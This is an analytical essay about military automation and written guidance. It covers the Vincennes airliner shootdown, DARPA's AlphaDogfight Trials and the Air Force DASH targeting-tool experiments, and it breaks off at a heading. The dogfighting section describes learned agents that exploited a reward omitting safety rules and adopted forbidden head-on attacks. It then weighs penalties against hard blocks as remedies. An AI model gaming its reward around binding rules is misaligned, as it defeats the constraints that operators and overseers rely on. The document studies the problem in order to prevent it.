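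Iran and Iraq were at war, and American warships were escorting tankers through the Gulf. An Iraqi jet had hit one of the warships, USS Stark, the year before. Intelligence reports warned of an Iranian attack around the 4 July weekend, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners also used. That morning, Iranian gunboats fired on a helicopter from the cruiser Vincennes. Vincennes and a frigate were shooting at the boats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late.

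Investigators recovered the ship's data tapes and compared them with what the crew remembered:

| Time (GMT) | What the system recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New track at 47 nautical miles, 900 feet | An operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, civilian IFF code only | The identification supervisor reported a military IFF code and a possible F-14 |
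| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship announced that it would engage at 20 miles; one officer called out that it might be an airliner |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain, Will Rogers, held fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Reports of falling altitude reached Rogers late in this minute |
| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | Rogers turned the firing key five seconds into this minute |

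The first missile hit 38 seconds after that, at 13,500 feet. The aircraft had climbed the whole way.

Vincennes broadcast five warnings on a military distress frequency and four on the civilian one. The Navy had briefed ships not to expect airliners to answer on the military frequency, and the pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to monitor the civilian one. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were for. Rogers's officers had permission to illuminate the aircraft with fire-control radar as a further warning, but the officer at the console did not complete the button sequence until after Rogers had turned the firing key. Airliners normally cannot detect such radar anyway.

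Rogers had known of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds. For much of that time the gunboats seemed the more urgent danger. A gun had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the desks.

The false report that the aircraft was descending came mainly from one petty officer, who kept announcing it over the internal circuit and was eventually yelling. That sailor's own console would have shown a steady climb. Rogers's chief air-defence adviser had the same figures on a console directly in front of him but passed on the report without looking at them. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Rogers could not have caught the mistake on the large screens, because they didn't show altitude in real time. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an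 explanation, in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort whatever doesn't fit.

The F-14 report had a more mechanical cause. The supervisor queried an aircraft by placing a window over it on the display, but the window did not move with the aircraft. The supervisor left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft parked at the airport may well have answered the query. The ship's main system never linked a military code to Flight 655.

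### The reverse of over-trust

The Department of Defense inquiry concluded that Aegis "functioned as designed", and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. The data were right, but an expectation formed by intelligence warnings and stress overrode them. In the Patriot cases, by contrast, people believed software that had mislabelled aircraft.

Kahn and colleagues present the case as an example of bias against automation, in a service that trained its sailors to put human decisions first. They slightly overstate the case when they write that Aegis had identified a civilian aircraft. Aegis could not tell one type of aircraft from another, as Crowe pointed out, and it did not recommend holding fire. It had recorded a climb, a civilian code and a position inside an air corridor, but someone still had to interpret that information. The crew also did not reject everything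 the machine showed them. They believed a fleeting military code because it fitted their fears, and overlooked the continuous civilian code that contradicted it.

A system that works as designed can also be badly designed for the job. The query window and the missing altitude display are two examples. Another is the display of the air corridor, which was 20 miles wide but appeared on a large screen as a single line. Flight 655 was well inside the corridor, about three miles from the centre, but Rogers counted that distance against it because other airliners had kept to the middle.

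Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought the last report of it "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Crowe also thought the F-14 report made little difference, because without it the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and the crew would probably have done the same.

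If Crowe was right, written guidance contributed more to the shootdown than any misreading did. The task force had ordered its ships to label all tracks from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The ROE required positive identification before an engagement, except against an aircraft that showed hostile intent or committed a hostile act. Another order described the most serious threat as a suicide attack by a craft that seemed to be behaving normally until the last moment, so normal airliner behavior would do little to reassure a crew that took the order seriously.

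But the guidance did not make the shootdown inevitable. The captain of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away in the same task force, watched the same aircraft and judged it no threat, partly because it gave off no radar signals. Some of the frigate's sailors recalled recognising it as a scheduled civilian flight. Their judgement was easier because the aircraft was not heading for them. Still, Rogers had already held fire once, at 20 miles, because his own ship had detected no such signals. He seems to have been still weighing the evidence then, and might have waited again if told that the aircraft was climbing, which makes Crist's view the more convincing.

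### Blame and repairs

On the day of the shootdown, President Reagan called it a "proper defensive action" and said the ship had "followed standing orders" (Reagan Library, 1988). By August the Pentagon had admitted the mistake but cleared the captain and crew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Crist had reported an administrative censure of one person, and a memo in the Department of Defense file instructed him to withdraw it. Crowe held Iran principally responsible, for starting the surface fight and letting an airliner fly into it.

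That account has been challenged. The inquiry itself recorded that Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the gunfight, and EBSCO's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iranian Civilian Plane* describes later scrutiny and legal challenges over this. In 1996 the United States compensated the victims' families without fully acknowledging responsibility.

The causes are also disputed. A 1992 thesis reproduced by The Black Vault, an online archive of declassified documents, explains the shootdown by organisation and context rather than stress. Some evidence in the inquiry supports this. On the way to the Gulf, Rogers had rearranged the watch so that a trusted adviser sat beside him and directed the air picture. This adviser also had to report both battles by radio. The air defence coordinator's role was reduced to little more than operating a console, and the officer filling it that day was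 inexperienced. Crist thought the change had removed a double check, but that Rogers could not have been expected to notice the loss.

Track numbers may have added to the confusion. Aegis first assigned the airliner the number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number that Sides was using. Minutes later, 4474 was assigned to a friendly aircraft about 110 miles away, and someone on Vincennes briefly called up its data. Investigators found that no second aircraft had shared the number 4131, but this does not rule out someone still using 4474 for the airliner.

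Some of the fixes changed guidance. Crist promised to have the order on tracks from Iran corrected, and the task force issued a new radio warning. Crowe wanted senior watch officers to confirm important reports, especially those that arrive just before a decision to fire. He also asked for the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and to separate crucial information from the rest.

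The Navy then set up a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Its researchers found that crews using the consoles of the period mixed up track numbers and clung to their first assessment of a threat, and they designed a new decision-support display in response. In a 1991 training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues, the Navy still told officers who were short of time and had no correct IFF reply that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". As quoted, the sentence makes no exception for airliners.

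### Does coding the guidance remove the conflict?

Software that contains the guidance should not be able to produce output that contradicts it. Vincennes is a useful test of this idea because coded and written rules were in force on the ship at the same time. One coded identification statement labelled unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" if they were flying above 55,000 feet at 1,150 knots or more, higher and faster than any airliner except Concorde. Flight 655 came nowhere near meeting these criteria, and the operator applied that label because of the written order.

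So the coded rule was the better of the two, perhaps partly because it had to be written in numbers. A numerical rule can also be tested in advance. At least 1,775 civilian flights passed through the Omani control centre in one week that July, and a reviewer with records of such traffic could count how many a proposed rule would label as enemies. An order covering every track from Iran would mislabel many civilian flights.

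If the Navy had coded that order faithfully, Aegis would have applied the order's label to the airliner as soon as it appeared. The software would then have matched the guidance, as it did when Patriot shot down the Tornado, but the label would still have been wrong.

Coded rules can also behave in ways their users don't expect. One such rule on Vincennes was meant to alert the crew to inbound aircraft between 15 and 30 miles away. Flight 655 flew through that band, but the investigators found that nothing had triggered an alert, and they gave no reason in that finding.

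Someone also has to choose which statements to switch on. Montgomery imagines a destroyer in the South China Sea whose crew follows peacetime procedure, which requires an operator's permission to fire. Supersonic missiles arrive within seconds and sink the ship before it can respond. Montgomery argues that crews may no longer have time for the human judgement such procedures require, and that separate peacetime and wartime settings work badly when peace and war are hard to tell apart. With Auto-Special on, the ship might survive, but its officers would have had to decide in port how much risk to accept of firing on an airliner that happened to meet the conditions.

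The conflict between guidance and machine therefore arises earlier, when officers write and select the conditions. This is often better, because officers can argue for weeks and consult a lawyer, while Rogers had less than four minutes. But they also know less than the crew will, because they cannot see the aircraft. Navy STP, a Navy technology programme, describes a project to give Aegis a monitoring agent trained by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error against a score. Its developers would have to express a commander's intent as a training goal, which is harder to check line by line than a list of conditions.

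## Learned dogfighting tactics and air combat training rules

In August 2020, a program that had learned to dogfight by trial and error beat an experienced US Air Force pilot 5–0 in a simulator. It won largely by flying straight at the pilot and shooting, an attack that Air Force rules forbid in training. Its developers had trained it to maximise a score that did not include those rules.

The program flew a simulated F-16 fighter itself rather than advising anyone. But software that recommends manoeuvres or plans of attack can learn the same way, and would then recommend whatever scored well in training.

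### Five fights against a pilot

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials contest to prepare for a larger programme called Air Combat Evolution. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is the organisers' account. Eight teams built agents, programs that choose actions, for close-range, one-against-one fights. In the first two trials the agents fought opponents built by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which also supplied the simulator. At the three-day final the agents also fought each other, and Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4.

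Heron's agent then met a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, call sign "Banger", who flew in a virtual-reality headset. The agent won most of the fights within moments of the merge, when two fighters first pass each other. In the fifth, Banger turned hard out of the agent's plane of motion and survived the early passes, but still lost. Banger never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation. It also reported that the agent would turn directly towards its opponent, fire, and veer away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision.

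Heron's five wins are a small sample, since an agent with a true win rate of only 55 per cent would win all five fights about one time in 20. But *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar result for Lockheed Martin's agent, which also beat a graduate of the weapons course 5–0 and took aggressive head-on shots. Both companies' agents used the same forbidden attack, which suggests that the cause was something they had in common.

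### The rule and its reasons

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020) came out six weeks before the final. It requires attackers to break off "any gun attack exceeding 135 degrees aspect inside 9,000 feet slant range". Aspect is the attacker's position measured as an angle from the target's tail, so the rule covers gun attacks from within 45 degrees of the target's nose. Slant range is the straight-line distance between the aircraft. The simulated gun reached only 3,000 feet, so every head-on shot in the contest fell inside the forbidden zone. Another rule requires aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart in most daytime training.

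Both rules appear under the heading of aircraft separation, next to an instruction to assume that the other pilot cannot see you. They are evidently meant mainly to prevent collisions. The Center for Public Integrity adds that a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris and wreck an engine, a reason that also applies in combat.

Pilots must follow the training rules unless a sufficiently senior commander grants a waiver, so these rules bind them much more tightly than doctrine does. But the rules cover only training, and the Air Force publishes its tactics, techniques and procedures separately, so the agents in the simulator broke no rule. They had, however, learned to fight in a way that Air Force pilots are not allowed to practise, and that becomes a conflict once the software flies near people or advises them.

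The U.S. Navy's *Air Combat Maneuvering*, a text for student pilots, also prohibits head-on gun attacks and requires a 500-foot "bubble" around each aircraft. It then warns that this distance may be wrong in war, because a pilot who keeps 500 feet away in a head-on pass may fly straight into the enemy's line of fire.

### What the reward left out

In the AlphaDogfight simulator, as Pope and colleagues describe it, one round of reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score) went like this:

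1. The simulator gave the agent the *state*: the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, and how much damage each had taken.
2. The agent's *policy*, a neural network that turns states into actions, picked an *action*, meaning settings for the throttle and the control surfaces.
3. The simulator moved both aircraft forward by a fiftieth of a second and returned a *reward*, a number that said how well things were going.
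4. The training program adjusted the network to make actions that led to a higher total reward more likely.

A fight could last 300 seconds, or 15,000 actions, and one training run covered tens of thousands of fights. At the start of training, an agent flies almost at random. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) quotes a member of Heron's team saying that a week before the first trial its agents were "not very good at flying at all".

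A rule can affect what a dogfighting agent learns only by changing the reward, the available actions or how the simulator responds. An aircraft in the simulator lost if it took too much damage or dropped below 1,000 feet, and a fight that ran out of time was a draw. Pope and colleagues do not list collision as a way to lose, or any limit on angle of attack.

The simulated gun fired no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and within about one degree of its nose, at a rate of

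damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

where d is the distance in feet. Damage was greatest at 500 feet, exactly where the training rule tells pilots to come no closer. Inside 500 feet an agent earned nothing, but it lost nothing either. Two jets that approach each other at 400 knots each close at about 1,350 feet per second, so a head-on pass gives each of them less than two seconds in which to do damage. At 1,000 feet the damage zone is only about 35 feet wide. An agent that corrects its aim 50 times a second from perfect data has an enormous advantage in a duel like that.

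Lockheed's design comes close to an experiment on how the reward affects tactics. Its agent switched between three policies, all trained in the same simulator with the same algorithm. Former and serving pilots helped shape the reward for the first policy, Control Zone, which included a term for getting behind the opponent's tail, the traditional goal of a dogfight. For the two "shooter" policies, the team replaced that term with one that depended only on where the agent's own nose pointed. Pope and colleagues explain that because the angle from the opponent's tail no longer mattered, the shooters "learn to attack from all sides, including head on". The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since the shooters also began their practice fights in different positions, but the explanation follows directly from the reward formula.

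Control Zone had a penalty for getting too close, but it applied only when the agent was behind its opponent and was meant to stop the agent from overshooting. The penalty had no effect in a head-on pass, so it did not implement the 500-foot rule, although a reader who saw "too close" in a list of reward terms might think it did.

DeMay and colleagues warn about adding extra reward terms. Developers add them because the basic score is sparse, and an agent that never happens to hit anything has nothing to learn from. But extra rewards often encourage unintended behaviour, and they can prevent the agent from finding the best solution because the developer has already specified part of it. Restricting solutions in this way is a drawback in a contest, but a safety rule is meant to exclude some winning solutions.

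### Adding the rule to training

The standard way to write the problem with a rule in it is to

maximise E[Σ_t r_t] subject to E[Σ_t c_t] ≤ L

where

- r_t is the reward at step t, with the sum taken over all the steps of a fight;
- c_t is the number of rule violations at step t;
- L is the highest number of violations per fight that the developers will accept;
- E means the average over many fights.

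Suppose a head-on attack, which the rules forbid, wins 80 per cent of simulated fights, and the best permitted attack wins 60 per cent. The agent scores 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and the developers subtract a penalty each time it attacks head-on.

| Penalty | Average score, head-on | Average score, permitted | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Head-on |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Head-on |
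| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Either |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Permitted |

The agent changes its choice once the penalty exceeds 0.2, the difference between the two win rates. This threshold depends on the scoring and the opponent. If a loss subtracts a point instead of scoring zero, the average scores become 0.6 for the head-on attack and 0.2 for the permitted one, and the penalty has to exceed 0.4. Under the original scoring, a penalty of 0.3 is enough against this opponent. But if another enemy cuts the permitted attack's success to 45 per cent, that attack scores 0.45 while the head-on attack scores 0.5 after the penalty, so the agent again has a reason to break the rule. The penalty therefore fails in the hardest fights, where following the rule most reduces the agent's chance of winning.

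If violations are instead limited to L = 0.05, the best policy is to attack head on in 5 per cent of fights, which gives an overall win rate of 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 60 = 61 per cent. The agent uses its whole allowance because each violation raises its chance of winning. Since the limit applies to an average, all the violations could fall in one type of fight, perhaps the one in which a collision is most likely. The Air Force's written rule allows no violations, so only a limit of zero matches it.

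Lockheed, for example, included an altitude penalty in the reward for the part of its agent that chose between policies. Flying too low subtracted up to 4 points per step, while having the opponent in the gunsight added up to 5, so a good shot from a dangerously low altitude could still score above zero. The team tested 13 versions of the agent in 300 fights each, and each version lost between zero and seven fights by flying too low. The version it entered in the final lost none that way. That is a good result, but 300 fights without such a loss can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 1 per cent.

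A hard block makes the forbidden action impossible instead of penalizing it. For a real gun, software could disable the trigger whenever the aspect exceeds 135 degrees inside 9,000 feet, so the agent could not fire however large the expected gain. The AlphaDogfight simulator had no trigger, so its designers would have had to cancel damage from the forbidden angles. The 500-foot rule is harder to enforce because, at a closing speed of 1,350 feet per second, an aircraft covers the last 500 feet in under 0.4 seconds. The block therefore has to predict a violation and start a turn well in advance. It also depends on sensors that measure angle and distance accurately. The block should be in place during training. Otherwise the agent will learn to set up head-on attacks, and in combat it will fly in front of an enemy's gun without being able to shoot.

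Human review can catch problems that nobody thought to define. No person can approve 50 actions a second, but people can review a tactic before a flight or a plan before an attack. Lockheed's team had a former pilot and an Air Force officer watch recordings of a few fights, and revised the rewards after hearing their comments. The head-on attacks remained after this review, presumably because everyone involved was trying to win a contest that allowed them.

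For a rule as precise as the one on gun attacks, the best of these options is a hard block, with people watching for violations it misses. A penalty suits preferences that a commander would sometimes give up for a large enough advantage. It is unsuitable for a rule that allows no exceptions, because the system will learn to break the rule when the reward outweighs the penalty.

### From the simulator to the X-62A

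After the contest, DARPA's programme moved to the X-62A, also called VISTA, an F-16 the Air Force had modified so that software could fly it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* describes a sequence in which engineers try new behaviour in a digital test environment, explore it on VISTA and validate it on uncrewed aircraft.

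These flights put people at risk of a fatal collision, and safety pilots sat in the cockpit, ready to take over from the learned agent. By September 2023 the team was ready to fly against a human pilot in another F-16. Freethink's *Watch the first AI vs. human dogfight using military jets* quotes a description of the build-up from defensive manoeuvres to offensive ones, and then to nose-to-nose passes "as close as 2,000 feet". That is four times the normal minimum distance and far more than the 100 feet of the simulator.

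AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that the safety pilots never had to take over in 21 test flights. This is encouraging, but it does not show whether the agents followed the training rules. Safety pilots step in to prevent accidents, and an agent could break the 135-degree rule without coming near one. A nose-to-nose pass at 2,000 feet obeys the separation rule, but if the agent simulated a shot during the pass, it would break the rule against head-on gun attacks within 9,000 feet.

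The software kept changing between flights, so a clean safety record for one version was weaker evidence that the next would be safe. After early flights, Freethink quoted Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, DARPA's programme manager, as saying that the team had met no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". Engineers fed the flight data back into the simulator for further training, according to Fortune (2024), which counted about two dozen more AI dogfights between September 2023 and May 2024. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how one team took a new type of neural network from training to live flight within six months.

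By May 2024, after what Johns Hopkins APL called "a battery of tests", the Air Force was confident enough to let its Secretary ride in the aircraft while AI flew it. The Air Force did not disclose who won the 2023 dogfights, but Fortune reported that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots.

A year later, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* reported that VISTA still lacked real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries, and any mission other than air-to-air combat. Two further programmes, AIR and VENOM, were meant to fill some of these gaps. AIR would have several agents fight with incomplete and uncertain information, and VENOM would use F-16s in their normal operational configuration as test aircraft.

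The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022) substantially revised the 2020 edition but kept its limits on head-on gun attacks and aircraft separation. At least for training, the Air Force was adapting the agents to its rules.

### A flaw in the simulator or a better tactic

One way to read the 2020 result is that the agents exploited a simulator that left out the dangers of a head-on attack. The software therefore lacked a constraint, one of the causes of conflict set out earlier. Its data was also unrealistically good, because Heron's agent knew the exact state of both aircraft, which Aviation Today (2020) pointed out never happens in a real theatre of war. Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commentated for DARPA, credited the agent with "superhuman aiming ability", but it aimed so well partly because it did not have to estimate anything. The gun formula did not account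 for ammunition or the time a shell takes to reach its target. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme, said the results came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers", and told Fortune (2020) that pilots "never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone".

The other reading is that the agents found a good tactic that pilots had neglected because peacetime rules kept them from practising it. GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute that entered one of the losing agents, noted that fighter pilots do not typically face an opponent to shoot, and that Heron's agent had learned to do so by itself. The Navy's warning about the 500-foot bubble lends this reading some support. So does the fact that the rule is based on weighing a pilot's life against a training benefit, since a wartime commander with uncrewed aircraft would weigh other things. A US Navy squadron commander, writing in The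 War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, thought the contest's artificiality was easy to scoff at, but saw value in the contest as a guide to where the military could use AI.

Both readings can be partly right, because the rule exists for more than one reason. War may justify a higher risk of collision, but it doesn't make debris less dangerous. Under the same invented win rates, if debris or a collision destroys more than a quarter of the aircraft that win head on, the head-on attack leaves a surviving winner in fewer than 60 per cent of fights. The permitted attack is then better even in war, assuming it carries no such risk itself. If the share destroyed is 5 per cent, the head-on attack keeps most of its advantage. A commander might accept losing far more than a quarter of the winning aircraft if they were cheap drones.

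The most direct test would be to retrain the agents in a better simulator, adding the missing features one at a time: noisy sensors, shells that take time to arrive, collisions that destroy both aircraft, and debris. If the agents give up head-on attacks once their data become noisy, the tactic depended on perfect information. If they still prefer head-on attacks with all the features added, the second reading becomes much stronger. The results also depend on the opponents. Banger used tactics close to standard F-16 manoeuvres and lasted longest after changing them, so pilots who had practised against head-on attacks for a month might do much better.

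For now, the first reading explains more of what happened. The simulator rewarded shots at 500 feet most, did not penalize coming closer and supplied perfect aim data, and two separately built agents converged on the attack that these conditions favoured. The X-62A flights can't settle the question while the agents have to follow training rules that forbid this attack. Testers could avoid this problem by using an uncrewed target, or by keeping the two aircraft at different altitudes and having a computer calculate whether the shots would have hit.

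## The US Air Force experiments with machine-generated attack options

In April 2025, the US Air Force began testing software that proposes attacks and other actions for people to accept, change or reject. It calls the experiments Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Some tools produced options more than a hundred times faster than people did, and the Air Force rated the best tool's plans sound about twice as often as people's. But it has not said publicly what counted as sound, so it is hard to tell from the results whether the plans agreed with written guidance.

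Most participants were air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign weapons to targets. Each event lasted about two weeks. Programmers worked next to the battle managers in Las Vegas and changed their software as they watched people use it.

### The Transformational Model

The experiments follow the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, which divides command and control into 52 decisions and lists the information each one needs. Thirteen of the decisions belong to battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. The model is closer to a specification that companies write software to meet than to an AI, although Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes it as one. An Air Force official told Breaking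 Defense that the model defines the decisions needed to transform something on the battlefield, for instance "transforming a tank into a non-tank".

The model is meant to set out what battle management "must do", rather than how battle managers work today. DefenseScoop's *Air Force develops new model for battle management* reports that Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the model, took this approach because analysts who watched command posts could describe what they saw but could not tell whether it was good. Brigadier General Jeff Valenzia, who led the team, expected the result to drive changes in TTPs. Software built to this model could therefore recommend something that current TTPs do not contain and still do what the Air Force asked for.

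After an earlier sprint in September 2024, which Brown, in *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war*, describes briefly, the series ran as follows:

| Event | Decision studied | Operators | Software teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Which actions are possible, permissible and desirable | US and Canadian | Four companies, one Air Force team |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon to use on a target | US | Six companies, one Air Force team |
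| DASH 3, September 2025 | Which full course of action to follow | US, Canadian and British | Six companies, one Air Force team |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | US Air Force and Space Force | Six companies, one Air Force team |
| DASH, July 2026 | Where to place forces and how to sustain them | US Air Force and Space Force | Companies and a military team |

The Air Force let each team choose its own design and has not said which tools used machine learning and which followed hand-written rules. Its officers' remarks suggest that at least some used large language models.

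### DASH 1 and the meaning of "permissible"

In DASH 1, the software had to identify what could be done about an object on the battlefield, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. The actions had to be "permissible", so the rules of engagement limited what the tools could recommend. Henley (2025) gives the official account in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

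Crews first fought a simulated battle with their usual equipment, then a similar one with the new software. With the software, they reached decisions in about a seventh of the time. It responded to more than twice as many problems as people had without it and generated three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team behind the experiment, said its errors were "on par with human error".

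The crews always had the software on their second attempt, after practising on a similar battle and spending days with the programmers. Practice alone is unlikely to have made them seven times faster, but it may account for some of the gain. A second group that repeated the battle without the software would have shown how much of the gain came from practice.

### DASH 2: accurate "on par" with people, and sometimes wrong

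In DASH 2, the software had to recommend the best available weapon for a given target. *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, a DefenseScoop article by a reporter who watched part of the event, describes 45-minute practice runs. When a tasking appeared, the software ranked suitable weapons, often with reasons. The options included Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers, and space and cyber capabilities, which Air Force battle managers do not normally handle.

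The official results come from the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (the Pentagon took that name in 2025). The software answered in less than ten seconds, and two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. Accuracy was "on par with human performance". For one company's algorithm, 70 per cent of recommendations were valid, and a single change would have raised that share to an estimated level of more than 90 per cent.

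Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team running the series, was less enthusiastic. The machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", General Claude said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. One plan, for example, used a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather, when the sensor might not detect the target. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that subtle errors like this are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct.

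The two accounts are compatible, because a tool can match people's error rate and still produce many more bad plans. General Claude said that people wrote three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software wrote ten in about eight seconds. If 70 per cent of plans are valid for both, people produce about one bad plan and the software produces three. Being "on par" with people may also be a low standard when they are working under severe time pressure with weapons they do not know.

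The kinds of error also matter. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the host squadron, said some decisions were inaccurate because the Air Force had not supplied weather variables, which a person would consider automatically. A tool without weather data will repeat the mistake in every plan that uses an infrared weapon, whereas tired people tend to make more varied mistakes.

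The published figures for speed and quantity are hard to reconcile. Going from 16 minutes to eight seconds is a 120-fold gain, but Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold gain by counting plans per second. Colonel John Ohlund, who by then led the team, told DefenseScoop that the machines were sixteen times faster. The 6,000 solutions to 20 problems average 300 per problem, far more than General Claude's ten. The ten may be what an operator saw after the software had cut down a longer list, or the output of a different tool. An operator can check ten plans but would find it much harder to check 300.

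### DASH 3: 97 per cent against 48

DASH 3 moved from single weapons to whole courses of action, which could include routes, refuelling, jamming and supporting aircraft. Crews had an hour to solve problems ranging from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software produced plans in under a minute and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

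In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Ohlund gave several reasons for caution about this large gap. The organisers had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also had to work with unclassified approximations of the weapons data they normally used. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, with the commander's intent and spreadsheets of weapon performance, but people, unlike the software, forgot or misremembered parts of it under stress.

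The company behind the 97 per cent result had also put the spreadsheets into a consistent format and translated the written parts for its software. This preparation was legitimate, but it means the result partly reflects how well people had cleaned the data. In a real operation, the data might arrive in several formats with nobody free to clean them.

The comparison is also uneven because it sets the best of several tools against ordinary human performance. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores, the best crew's score, or the number of plans it graded. Finney had said that the DASH series was meant to show whether the process improved, not which company was better. For that purpose, the more useful number would be the share of valid plans among those that crews chose with the software's help, which the Air Force has not published either.

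DASH 3 did not settle the weather problem either. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced effects such as a closed airfield or a delay, a method called white carding. This can test whether a crew and its tool can replan around a closed runway, but not whether the tool would now avoid sending an infrared weapon into cloud. Ohlund also said that the organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning the incorrect or irrelevant outputs that language models sometimes produce, but a plan with no invented facts can still omit an important fact.

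First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew something to build on. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of the 13 steps towards an executable plan.

### Chained tools and changing rules in 2026

In the May 2026 event, called MASH because it combined multiple decisions, each tool passed its output to the next. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that the first tool recommended actions against a target, the second ranked weapons for each action, and the third added the support each pairing of action and weapon needed. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory moved data between the tools. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* adds that each simulation used tools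 from three different teams.

Errors can compound when tools are chained. If each of three steps is right 90 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the chain is right about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). At 97 per cent per step, it is right about 91 per cent of the time. A mistake about what is permissible is especially troublesome at the first step, because the later tools may then work out the best weapon, route and refuelling plan for an attack that the ROE forbid.

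Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a team that had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking could complete five or six in that time with the software. Each therefore took roughly ten minutes, far longer than the seconds earlier tools took to produce options. People presumably spent most of the ten minutes reading, checking and coordinating. The gain is close to the seven-fold gain in DASH 1, which suggests that a crew's speed depends much more on this human work than on how quickly the software writes plans.

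Some of the recommendations needed authority that the operator did not have. Ohlund noted that an Air Force battle manager cannot order a space or cyber attack, but can prepare the option for a general who can. Even a valid plan is then only a request, and how soon it can be carried out depends on how long the general takes to answer.

The next event ran from 13 to 23 July 2026. Govly's *AFRL Solicitation* (2026) lists its subject as "Posture and Sustain Assets" and the maximum award as $36,000 per company. G2Xchange lists tasks such as finding gaps in a force's position, weighing trade-offs and assessing an enemy's possible counter-moves. The official caption in Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) says teams also built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action. A member of the Space Force led the crew.

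Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement during play. This comes closer than anything in the 2025 accounts to testing a conflict between a recommendation and binding orders. If, halfway through an hour of play, a commander forbids attacks within 20 miles of a border, someone has to enter the new limit, every tool in use has to receive it, and the software has to withdraw forbidden options already on the screen. A useful test would record how long those options stayed there and whether crews noticed them. The Air Force has published no such figures, and no validity scores for either 2026 event.

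### Who judged the plans

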